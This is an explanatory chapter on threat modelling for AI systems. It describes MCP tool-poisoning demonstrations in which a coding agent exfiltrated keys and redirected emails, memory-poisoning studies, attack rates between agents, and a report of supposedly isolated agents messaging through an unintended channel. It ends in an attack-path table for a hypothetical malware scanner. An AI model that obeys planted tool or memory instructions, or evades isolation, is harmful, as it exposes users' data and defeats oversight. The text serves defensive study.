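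A compromise is to limit the size of each update and then take the mean. With a limit of 2.0, the two Welsh speakers would move the parameter by 0.4 per round, but two adversarial clients could move it just as far. The developer cannot distinguish the two pairs from the submitted numbers alone and needs other evidence, such as a check that each client is a real device, or a trusted set of Welsh sentences for testing the updated model.

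### How a model uses a tool protocol

A language model needs other software to book a meeting or search a database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to such software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

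An application that uses the protocol connects to one or more servers that offer tools. Each server first sends the name of every tool and a description in ordinary language, and the application adds these to the model's context. When a user makes a request, the model chooses a tool and writes a call to it. The application sends the call to the server and adds the result to the context. A tool's owner can therefore add text to the model's context before anyone has used the tool.

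Authentication protects part of this exchange. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a rule that binds an application's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so that the application cannot reuse them with a different one. This makes some kinds of impersonation harder, but a tool's description may still be unsafe to follow, because authentication proves who sent a message without showing what the sender intends.

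### The Invariant Labs demonstration

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrates an attack using a tool that supposedly adds two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to the model, a form of indirect prompt injection that the security company calls tool poisoning. The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent, and asked the agent to add two numbers. It read a credentials file and a private login key from the user's computer and sent them to the tool's server as part of the request. Cursor asked the user for permission first, but the dialog showed a simplified summary that hid the stolen data.

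In another experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one. A tool description on the malicious server contained an instruction to change the recipient of every email. The agent then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. It did not have to call the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls would show only the trusted email tool, with the false recipient in the request details.

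Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full tool descriptions and storing a hash of each one, so that the application can detect if a server changes a description after the user has approved it. The hash would not reveal a change in what the tool does if the description stayed the same. The company also recommends stricter limits on how data move between servers. This is its most important proposal, since the email experiment worked only because text from one server could affect the use of another server's tool.

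A tool can carry labels, such as one stating that it only reads data. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers point out that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. An application can use a trusted server's labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, but a guarantee has to come from network controls or running the tool in an isolated environment.

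### Attack rates for tool protocols

The Invariant Labs experiments show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they work. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) tested poisoned descriptions with the real tools of 45 MCP servers. Each test added a poisoned description to a model's context, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded whether it tried to use a legitimate tool for the malicious purpose. Across 20 models and settings, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded on average. Descriptions that changed one detail of a request, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Every model refused in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the malicious instruction, not because it recognised an attack.

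Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable. One small model followed 41.8% of the malicious instructions with its reasoning mode on and 14.0% with it off. They attribute the greater vulnerability to these models being better at following instructions in general, which would make the problem worse as models improve.

More recent results do not show such a simple trend. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including several released in 2026, with the same tools and surrounding software. Across 3,375 trials covering 25 types of attack, 64.4% of attacks succeeded on average. The lowest rates were 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, well below the 61.1% and 64.5% for two small models that run on a single workstation. Grok 4.3 had the highest rate, 81.6%. Capability alone is therefore a poor predictor of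 how often attacks succeed, and developers' training choices probably matter too.

The study is especially useful for analysing channels because it separates attacks the model can observe from those in the surrounding software and network. The table gives results for five of the attack types.

| What the adversary does | Mean success rate | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects the connection to a different endpoint | 100% | 100% for every model |
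| Sets up a server with a name that resembles a legitimate one | 94.8% | 73.3–100% |
| Inserts fabricated protocol responses (replay injection) | 56.3% | 0–100% |
| Uses a tool's description to change details of a request | 43.0% | 0–100% |
| Intercepts messages and changes them in transit | 25.2% | 6.7–40% |

Redirection succeeds against every model because the model has no part in choosing which machine the software connects to, so a better model cannot prevent it. By contrast, the success rate of malicious descriptions ranged from zero against Claude Opus 4.7 to 100% against Gemini 3.1, so a company could reduce that risk considerably by choosing a different model. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar difference in a related system for offering tools to agents. Attacks on the way tools register succeeded almost as often against newer models as against older ones, while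 attacks that relied on the wording of a description were generally less effective against newer models.

Birhan and colleagues also tested a defence in which another model scans users' requests, tool descriptions and tool results. Across eight attack types and four models, scanning reduced the attacks' average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%, but redirection still succeeded every time. The scanner examines a tool's result only after the tool has run, so it cannot undo a file deletion.

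These rates assume that the adversary has already delivered the attack, so they give little information about how often that happens in practice. For most attack types, a language model judged the outcome. A second model repeated the judgements and agreed with the first on 84.2% of trials. The large differences between attacks are probably real, but a gap of a few percentage points between two tested models is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

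NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends blocking all outbound connections except those the agent needs, and keeping long-lived credentials out of its reach. If a task requires a credential, the agent should get one that works only for that task and expires soon afterwards. The credential rule would have left Cursor with no private key to send in the first Invariant Labs experiment. The connection rule alone would not have helped, since the user had approved the malicious server. Neither rule would have stopped the redirected emails, which were sent through the trusted email tool. To stop those, the application would have to compare the recipient with the one the user named.

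### Messages between agents

Suppose the company with the email assistant divides the work between two agents. One reads incoming mail and summarises requests, and the other has access to the accounting software. A stranger emails a request to change a supplier's bank details. The reading agent includes the request in its summary, signs the summary and sends it over an encrypted link. The accounting agent verifies the signature and makes the change.

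Every check on the channel has worked correctly. The signature verifies that the message came from the other agent, but the content came from a stranger, and the signature makes it look more trustworthy than the original email. The summary should therefore carry a record of its sources. Ordinary software could then require a person's approval for any payment change based on outside email, whichever agent requests it.

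The Model Context Protocol maintainers discuss a broader version of this rule, in which the application treats the whole session as tainted once an agent has read untrusted content and restricts any action that could send data out. They argue that a tool's risk depends on what else is available in the session. A tool that searches email is fairly safe by itself, but an agent that can also read strangers' web pages and send messages could leak private mail. The rule would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because much of what people want agents to do involves reading outside content and then acting on it.

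An agent may also face a hostile agent that adapts its messages to the replies it receives. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes 945 contests in which one language model attacked another over several turns. The attacker succeeded in 108, or 11.4%. The defenders had different weaknesses. In a repeat of two scenarios with 60 contests per defender, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to protect a secret in 30, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the attacker falsely claimed authority, Gemini gave in 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Claude never.

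Authentication would help against false claims of authority, provided that software checks the claims and the agent cannot overrule the check. It would not protect a secret from a known business partner's agent that keeps asking for it, so the safest course is not to give the secret to the agent being asked.

### Radio links that contain models

This section has so far treated a channel as a path between components, with the model at one end. Semantic communication makes the channel and the model harder to separate because the link itself relies on trained models. A conventional radio link is designed to deliver an exact copy of the sender's bits. In a semantic link, a trained model called the encoder extracts the information that matters for a task and transmits a compact representation of it. A second model, the decoder, reconstructs the meaning at the other end. The two may also share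 knowledge, such as a database of objects and the relations between them, so that the sender can leave out information the receiver already has.

A roadside camera might send a car a short code for "cyclist approaching from the left" instead of a video. This saves bandwidth, but the message's meaning depends on how the camera's and the car's models learned to interpret the code. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, point out that the meaning can be corrupted even if the transmission is reliable and the encryption is intact.

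An adversary can alter the scene so that the encoder produces a misleading representation, which the radio then transmits accurately. Poisoned training data can gradually change how the encoder and decoder relate signals to meanings. An adversary can also interfere with the knowledge that the encoder and decoder share. For example, if a camera receives an update that renumbers its codes and the car that uses its signals does not, the car may interpret the code for a cyclist as an empty lane. Blocking one update could be enough to cause this error, and the usual measures of link quality, such as the share of packets that arrive, would not reveal it.

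Some designs also remove the stage where a conventional system would check the bits. DeepJSCC, a system for images, sends the learned representation directly over the radio channel and tolerates distortion on the way. Because the receiver does not expect an exact copy, an ordinary hash cannot verify the received signal. An adversary with a transmitter could add interference that exploits the decoder's weaknesses, which would be both an attack on the channel and evasion of a model.

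An analyst can still treat the encoder, the radio path, the decoder and the shared knowledge in such a link as separate components, each with its own training or update process. Encryption and authentication protect the radio path where the design permits them. The models need the same protection as any others, including limits on who can train them. The car should also refuse messages from a camera whose version of the shared knowledge differs from its own.

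To check whether the decoded message is true to the original, the operator can send test scenes with known meanings and compare the results, but these tests are likely to miss a backdoor. For an important decision such as braking, the car should therefore treat the decoded message like any other model's output and check it against its own sensors where they can see the road.

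## Attacks that involve several components

An analyst assessing the spam filter may accept that 2% of malicious emails get through, because employees read their own mail and can ignore a suspicious message. An analyst assessing the email assistant may accept that it sometimes follows instructions in an email, because the filter removes malicious mail first. Each judgement is reasonable but relies on the other component. If an outsider sends 100 emails with instructions for the assistant, about two will reach it, and no employee will read them before it acts. The number could be much higher, because the filter learned to recognise advertising, and a polite request to forward an invoice doesn't look like advertising.

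### The argument from composition

The example illustrates a general objection to dividing a system into components. The argument has three premises:

1. The analyst examines each component separately.
2. The analyst accepts each component under assumptions about the others.
3. An adversary can make some of those assumptions false.

A system may therefore be insecure even if every component passed its review. McGraw and colleagues similarly call security "an emergent property of a system". The third premise is the most open to dispute, because an assumption is harmless if no adversary can break it.

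Defenders of decomposition can reply that dividing the system lets analysts find the problem, provided they write down the assumptions at each boundary and check them. The filter's analyst would write that up to 2% of malicious mail gets through and that nobody has tested the filter on instructions aimed at language models. The assistant's analyst would write that incoming mail contains no such instructions. Anyone who compares the two notes can see the conflict before an attack and add a control, such as asking an employee to confirm before the assistant forwards anything. McGraw and colleagues add that separate components form natural trust boundaries where designers can place controls.

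This reply works when someone identifies the assumption and a check at the boundary can test it. Agent memory, feedback loops and shared suppliers make it difficult to identify the assumption, to test it, or both.

### Memory that acts like training

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next unless other software saves it. Many assistants and agents therefore have a memory system, which writes notes during or after a session and retrieves the relevant ones later. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two functions, which in words are:

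memory after session t = update(memory after session t − 1, record of session t)

context at the start of session t = request + retrieve(memory after session t − 1, request)

If an agent reads a malicious web page in session 3, a memory update can save the page's text, which can then affect session 20, after the page has left the context. This resembles poisoning because past data change how the system handles new requests. But the model's parameters stay the same, so checking the model file or testing the model with an empty memory would not reveal the attack.

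Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured this attack on six models. They added text to ordinary documents to make an assistant store a false memory about its user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain address. The attack has to succeed at three stages: the system stores the memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the results were:

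| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it for a related task | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The first column covers models that managed their own memory, while a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The team tested the stages separately and then estimated the whole attack's success rate. The estimates ranged from 3% to 66% for related tasks and from 0% to 5% for unrelated ones.

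The models differ most in what they store. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely accepted a false memory, but it acted on most of those already stored. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the surrounding software was modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, so a reviewer who tests the model in one product cannot assume the same result in another.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how often a new attack would work.

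### How long a planted memory lasts

Yang and colleagues planted a passage in one tool result during an agent's first session, then let the agent do ordinary tasks over many sessions. They tested five memory systems. With passages optimised for each system, the agent pursued the adversary's objective in 9% to 46% of later tasks. The rate was lowest for Graphiti, even though it had stored the passage in every run. Graphiti keeps fuller records of past sessions but retrieves short facts about how things are related, and these often leave out the malicious text.

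Existing memories can weaken the attack, a protection that a new user's assistant lacks. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations, the rates fell to between zero and 5.3%. Letta, one of the most vulnerable systems without this history, fell to zero. But Memora, which had the highest rate, still led the agent to pursue the adversary's objective at least once in 45% of runs, and a single success, such as one forwarded invoice, may be enough for the adversary. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly reports that a Llama model with enough correct examples in memory resisted the attack completely, even after the system had accepted the poison.

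Design choices also affect how vulnerable an agent is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents and finds Hermes substantially more vulnerable than OpenClaw. Hermes has looser rules about what to store, and it automatically adds its saved memory to the system prompt at the start of each session. Removing either feature would make an agent worse at long tasks.

Companies already try to influence assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic, most of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All the prompts came from legitimate businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft did not measure how many of the attempts succeeded.

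The reply to the argument from composition partly works here. An analyst can draw a trust boundary between what an agent reads and what it stores, and protect the memory like a training archive by recording each entry's source and making it possible to restore earlier versions. Deleting a false memory is also much easier than removing a backdoor from a model's parameters. But a rule to store only what the user has asked the assistant to remember would still let through the prompt behind a summary button, because it arrives as the user's own request. A false preference can also be harmless as text and become dangerous only when a later task involves sending a file.

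Instructions to the model cannot reliably replace such a boundary. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a system prompt to prevent false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, which reduced the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored them from 95.0% to 6.2%. An attack adapted to the new prompt raised the rate to 64.6%.

### Outputs that return as inputs

Most diagrams show training data, inputs and outputs as separate components. A feedback loop connects them when outputs leave the system and later return as new data. McGraw and colleagues mention a rumour that Google Translate once learned from web pages it had translated.

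The spam filter can form such a loop inside one organisation. It labels incoming mail, and the collection program keeps those labels unless an employee corrects them. Suppose an adversary causes 100 wrong labels, and each week's wrong labels lead the next version of the filter to make 80% as many new ones. The total is 100 + 80 + 64 + …, or in general:

total wrong labels = initial wrong labels ÷ (1 − g)

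Here g, the number of new wrong labels that each old one causes, is 0.8, so the total is 500. If employees correct half of the wrong labels before each retraining, g falls to 0.4 and the total to about 167. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A real filter's g would change over time, but the example shows why a review of a single week could greatly underestimate the damage.

The memory experiments measured a loop in which an agent acts on a planted memory and the record of what it did can become another memory. Yang and colleagues found that, with the optimised passages, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved any poison included entries written or altered after the original attack. The benchmark left retrieved memories out of the record it saved, so the system was not simply copying old notes back into memory. Deleting the original entry would therefore not always end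 the attack.

Other loops pass through people. Brauchler describes how *World of Warcraft* players filled a Reddit thread with excitement about a fictional character called Glorbo, and an article-writing model produced a news story about it. Another model searching for confirmation could then have found a published article. Brauchler uses "persistent world" to describe systems in which one person's data can affect the responses others receive, either through continuous training or because the model reads shared material.

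Within the organisation, the analyst can check the assumption that people assigned the labels. The collection program can record whether each label came from the filter or an employee, and the training program can give the filter's own labels less weight or ignore them. Text from the open web is much harder to check because it seldom carries a reliable record of which model wrote it or what data that model had received. An analyst who draws an arrow from outputs back to inputs can see the assumption but still lacks the record needed to check it.

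### Suppliers that several components share

Redundant controls protect a system only if they can fail independently. Suppose a company uses two detectors, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss the same attack in 0.01% of cases. Now suppose both use the same software library, and there is a 0.5% chance that an adversary has compromised it and can disable both detectors. The probability that both fail becomes:

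0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

This is about fifty times as high as before, although neither detector alone is noticeably worse. McGraw and colleagues note that redundant measures together can protect far better than any one of them, but a shared supplier can remove much of that advantage.

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs use many different language models. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the attack began with a compromised dependency, Trivy, a security scanner that developers used to find vulnerabilities. That compromise exposed an access token, and malicious versions of LiteLLM and another package, Telnyx, then appeared on the index. These versions stole credentials and files from computers that installed them.

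*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions in 46 minutes. The number of victims may be lower, since automated systems may download a package repeatedly. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not exclude the malicious versions. Restricting versions is a useful defence, but it can delay security fixes.

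One of the victims was Mercor, a company that provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. These reports do not claim that anyone altered the training data. But when two developers buy data from the same supplier, a company that uses one developer's model to check the other's might wrongly assume that the two have nothing in common.

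A data flow diagram would not show this problem, because the shared library need not lie on any connection between the components. In addition to the list of machines and accounts, the analyst needs a list of packages and suppliers, and should look for names that appear under more than one component. Even a careful list may include only direct suppliers. A customer of Mercor could have recorded the assumption that Mercor's software was safe, but would have had little means of checking every library Mercor used.

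### BIML's ten system-wide risks

The table groups the ten system-wide risks in McGraw and colleagues' analysis by where the problem appears.

| Where it arises | Risk | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Between parts | Error propagation | A wrong output becomes an input to another decision and has unforeseen effects |
| Between parts | Data integrity | Someone alters data on the way to or from a remote component |
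| Between parts | API encoding | Software confuses data with commands at an interface between programs |
| Between parts | Denial of service | A decision process stops because it depends on a model that is unavailable |
| In operators | Overconfidence | Staff trust the outputs too much and are less likely to notice an attack |
| In operators | Loss of confidence | Staff see some errors and abandon a system that may still outperform the alternatives |
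| In operators | Cry wolf | Staff ignore a system that raises too many alarms |
| In operators | Insider | An employee sabotages the system, perhaps through poisoning that is hard to trace |
| In society | Black box discrimination | Biased outputs lead to unfair decisions about credit, jobs or medical care |
| In society | Public perception | Publicised failures, such as Tay's, damage a company's reputation or influence policy |

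An analyst can address risks between components by writing down an assumption about each connection. For error propagation, the assumption should cover how much harm an error could do as well as how often errors occur. A spam filter that misplaces one email in 1,000 may be acceptable for newsletters, but the same filter could lose the organisation a large contract if it misplaces a bid and the purchasing department automatically rejects every supplier whose bid it has not seen by the deadline.

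Risks from operators are harder to assign to a boundary. Staff can be overconfident in the system or lose confidence in it, and a warning that makes them more alert to errors may persuade some to stop using it. An adversary can exploit either problem, by getting a false output past staff who trust the system or by flooding staff who doubt it with alarms, as with the intrusion detector that operators switched off. Useful checks would include how often staff overrule the model and whether they were right to do so.

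Discrimination often begins in the data and can occur without an adversary. A threat model limited to deliberate attacks would miss it, as would a component review that measures only average accuracy. Finding it requires comparing outcomes among the people affected, who may not appear in a diagram of the system's components.

The ten risks don't include feedback loops, which McGraw and colleagues list under raw data, or the failure of a supplier that several components share. An analyst should add both to any review of the whole system.

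### The model as a possible adversary

Models-As-Threat-Actors, a method that Brauchler proposed for NCC Group, assumes that a model that reads untrusted input may act on behalf of whoever supplied it. This is more pessimistic than the usual approach, which treats a model as a component that does a job and sometimes fails. The assumption is useful even if the model has no intentions of its own. The analyst asks what the supplier of the input could do with the model's access, and removes any access that the company would not give that person directly.

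For example, a shop's chatbot might be able to read every customer's orders but be told to discuss only the current customer's. Under Brauchler's method, the analyst assumes that a hostile customer controls the chatbot and could therefore see all the orders. The solution is to have the database check the customer's identity and return only that customer's orders, whatever the chatbot requests.

A model that holds a secret can leak it even when its output is tightly restricted. Brauchler describes an application that responds to a joke with only "funny" or "unfunny". If an outsider can make the model use those two words to answer yes-or-no questions about its system prompt, five questions are enough to identify one of 26 letters, because five such answers can distinguish 32 possibilities. Passwords therefore don't belong in a prompt.

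Brauchler recommends ordinary access controls and output checks because the model cannot be relied on to restrict its own behaviour. Additional models that monitor for suspicious behaviour may help, but he considers them too weak to be the main defence.

His design for handling untrusted text uses two models and, as with the calendar assistant, keeps the text away from the component that can take actions. Suppose the shop's chatbot summarises product reviews written by strangers. The main model, which can place orders, never receives the reviews. It writes a placeholder where the summary should go, and a second model with no access to accounts or orders produces the summary. Ordinary software then replaces the placeholder with the summary before the customer sees the answer. A malicious review can distort the summary but cannot make the main model buy anything.

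This protection fails if the application sends the displayed answer back to the main model when the customer asks another question, because the malicious text then reaches that model. To prevent this, the application has to keep the placeholder in the main model's copy of the conversation.

A system can keep using a model that is treated as a possible adversary. Brauchler gives the example of a factory where a model stops production when it detects a danger to life. A faulty or manipulated model might fail to stop the machines, so the factory should also have simple automatic rules, such as stopping them above a fixed temperature. He suggests adjusting the model until needless shutdowns are rare enough to tolerate. That is reasonable for ordinary errors but weaker against a saboteur, who can look for new inputs that trigger a shutdown after each adjustment. The factory could limit who can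 influence the model's inputs and have a person investigate repeated shutdowns, while keeping the safety rules in force.

The analyst should therefore keep the model in the diagram as a component, then review the system again, treating the model as an adversary. This is most important for language models with tools, but it also applies to the spam filter. A sender who controls the filter's decision can deliver any email, so the organisation should make sure that opening an attachment doesn't expose the whole network.

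Reviewing each model on its own can repeat the mistake described in the argument from composition. One agent may read customer records without internet access, while another has internet access but cannot read the records. Each looks acceptable alone, but together they could leak the records if the first finds a way to pass information to the second. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages through a channel their designers had not intended. Unless the company has tested the isolation between two agents, its analyst should assume that an adversary who controls one can use the access of both.

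## Building a threat model from the components

A hypothetical company sells a malware scanner that runs on 50,000 of its customers' computers. Customers upload suspicious files, which the company labels and adds to a training archive. It retrains its detection model every week and sends the new version to those computers. When a scanner finds something, it sends an alert to the company, where a language model rented from an outside supplier summarises the alert and sets its priority. Human analysts then decide whether to warn the customer.

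A small team can build a threat model for this system in ten steps:

1. State what the system must do.
2. Draw the components and the data flows between them.
3. Mark the trust boundaries.
4. List the adversaries and what each can reach.
5. Fill in a table of components against adversaries' goals.
6. Join entries from the table into attack paths.
7. Rank the paths.
8. Assign controls.
9. Test the system with the controls in place.
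10. Revise the threat model when the data, the model or the connections change.

The team will rarely finish in one pass, because working out an attack path often reveals a connection that is missing from the diagram and has to be added.

### Objectives, components and boundaries

"Protect customers from malware" is too vague to test, so the company writes five objectives:

- The scanner blocks at least 99% of the malware in a monthly test.
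- It blocks no more than one in 100,000 legitimate files.
- Each new model reaches 95% of customers' machines within 24 hours.
- A human analyst examines every alert about a serious infection within four hours.
- Nobody outside the company can read the files that customers upload.

Some of these limits conflict. A scanner that blocks more files will catch more malware but will also block more legitimate programs. Writing down limits for both missed malware and blocked legitimate programs stops an engineer from meeting one by quietly exceeding the other.

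The team then follows the data through the system and notes where they pass into a more trusted zone.

| Data flow | Trust boundary |
|---|---|
| Files on a customer's machine to the scanner | From possible attackers to a program that can read and delete any file |
| Uploaded files to the company | From any customer to the company's machines |
| Labelled samples to weekly training | From one customer's upload to a model that all customers share |
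| New model to evaluation and the release server | None, if only the release team can write to both |
| Updates to customers' scanners | From the company to every customer's machine |
| Alerts to the language model | From text that attackers may have written to the model's prompt |
| Summaries and priorities to analysts | From a model's output to a person's decision |

The company cannot inspect the language model or the supplier's machines, so the team records its assumptions about the supplier and the reasons for them, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend in their asset-centric approach.

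The most likely adversary is a malware author who buys a licence. They can then upload samples and choose the names and contents of files that the scanner will examine. They can also test files on their own copy as often as they like without the company seeing. An intruder with a stolen staff password has more access, perhaps to the training archive or the release server. A dishonest employee on the release team already has such access. A rival or an extortionist may have only a customer account and want to ruin the scanner's reputation. The suppliers of the language model and the software libraries also belong on the list, because somebody could attack the company through them.

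### STRIDE as a source of questions

Once the diagram is finished, STRIDE helps the team think of threats. Its six types of threat are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights the adversary should not have). *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that STRIDE links each kind of element in a data flow diagram to the types of threat that apply to it. For example, the team asks whether each data store could disclose information.

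Some of the questions suit the scanner well. For the update channel, spoofing could be an impostor's update server, and denial of service could be blocked updates. For the training archive, repudiation could be an employee changing a label and later denying it. A team thinking only about outsiders could easily miss that threat.

Poisoning fits STRIDE less neatly. A malware author who uploads misleading samples from their own account through the company's form has not impersonated anyone or gained any extra rights. The team could call it tampering, but only if someone already sees an upload as a change to the model. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say it is widely recognised that risk-analysis methods developed for enterprise software no longer suit machine learning very well. Researchers have responded by extending STRIDE. Mauri and Damiani, for instance, added the assets that an AI system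 uses in data collection, training and deployment.

Even a modest diagram raises many questions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed a business reporting system with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Asking all six questions about each of the 46 elements would require 276 answers, although the standard links rule some out. The scanner's team may therefore want to start with the flows that cross a trust boundary.

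### Components against goals

The team now writes down how an adversary could pursue each goal through each component. The goals "stop or slow", "degrade or steer" and "discredit" cover the attacks on operation.

| Component | Stop or slow | Degrade or steer | Discredit | Reach something else | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files to be scanned | Files that take minutes to examine delay every scan | The author alters malware so that it looks harmless | Harmless files that set off alarms annoy customers | A file exploits a flaw in the scanner and takes over the machine | The author finds out what a purchased copy misses |
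| Samples and weekly training | A flood of uploads delays the labelling of new malware | Poisoned samples teach the model to accept one kind of malware | Poisoned samples make the model block a popular program | Malware escapes from the machine where the company tests it | An intruder reads customers' uploaded files |
| Model and scanning program | A changed setting makes the scanner crash | A changed threshold lets borderline files through | A changed threshold multiplies false alarms | A malicious library runs code on the training machines | A competitor copies the model from an installed scanner |
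| Update channel | Blocked updates leave customers with an old model | A false update makes the scanner ignore certain malware | A faulty update stops customers' computers from starting | A false update installs a program that steals data | An eavesdropper finds out which companies use the scanner |
| Alert summariser | Very long text makes each summary slow and expensive | Text in a file name makes an infection sound like a false alarm | Invented details make analysts distrust every summary | The model's account gives access to other customers' alerts | Summaries reveal how the scanner recognises malware |

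Filling every cell forces the team to consider combinations it would otherwise miss. Some combinations will be impossible, and a short note explaining why is enough. The table is a poor guide to priorities because it gives a blocked update and a false update equal space, regardless of how serious each is.

The discredit column matters because customers can switch the scanner off. An adversary might make it block a popular accounting program every Monday. Customers would then tell the scanner to ignore that program's folder, and the adversary could place malware there. The false alarms are an attack on operation, and the infection that follows is an attack through the system. A team that reviewed only cases of missed malware would not find this path, because the model might still detect the file if the folder were scanned.

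### Catalogues for adding detail

STRIDE questions are general, so the team needs another source for what adversaries do. For attacks on AI, it can use ATLAS, whose entries are most useful when the team turns cells into attack steps. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It thinks ATLAS can help but rates it only "Assess", so it does not recommend that everyone adopt it.

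The catalogue changes quickly. It had 66 techniques in version 5.0.0 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) and 84 in version 5.1.0 by November 2025 (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. They count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies in the project's latest phase, many of them about agents. The scanner's team should record which version it used, because a technique missing from an older threat model may not have been in the catalogue yet.

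Users can now filter ATLAS techniques by maturity, which helps a small team decide what to read first. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and the higher levels require stronger evidence of use. The label is based on what people have published about a technique, not on how well it would work against this scanner. Attacks that adversaries keep secret therefore do not raise a technique's rating.

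The team can use ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusion techniques, for conventional steps such as stealing a password and moving to the release server. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20, released in October 2026, which adds techniques that target AI or use it. The two catalogues now overlap more, but the team still needs both to analyse a hijacked update.

OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, maintains a shorter list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the ten risks in December 2025. Most of them apply to the summariser, even though it is a very limited agent that can only look up earlier alerts and set priorities.

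| OWASP entry | Application to the alert summariser |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text in a file name contains an instruction to call the alert harmless |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The model uses its power to set priorities to push a real infection down the queue |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Its account can read every customer's alerts |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An intruder at the supplier replaces the model |
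| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Does not apply while the model has no way to run code |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | An old alert contains planted text, which the model looks up when it summarises a new one |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Does not apply, because there is only one agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | An analyst accepts a wrong summary, and the verdict becomes a training label |
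| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident summary persuades a tired analyst to close the alert |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The model departs from its task without an outsider's influence |

The list of data flows is missing one that the entry on cascading failures implies. If analysts' verdicts become training labels, data must flow from the alert queue back to the archive. The team has to add this flow to the diagram and ask who can influence it.

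Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the risks as what early users of agents have experienced, but their announcement names an incident for only six of the ten, and none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or exploited trust. The list is a good check for omissions, but the company can't tell from its order which risk is greatest in its own system.

### From table entries to attack paths

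The team next joins entries from the table into attack paths. Drawing several paths in one diagram can reveal a shared step. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID, 2026) used this approach to investigate the agent software OpenClaw. Its analysts matched the software's behaviour to ATLAS techniques and drew the flow of attacks to find chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries depend on. MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* also announces version 4 of Attack Flow, a tool for arranging evidence from an incident into connected steps.

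The scanner's team chooses three paths that end in the same harm, an infection that the scanner misses. It estimates how likely one determined malware author is to succeed by each path within a year. The probabilities are invented.

| Path | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | Misleading samples enter the archive (0.6), the new model accepts the malware (0.3), evaluation fails to reveal the change (0.5) | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
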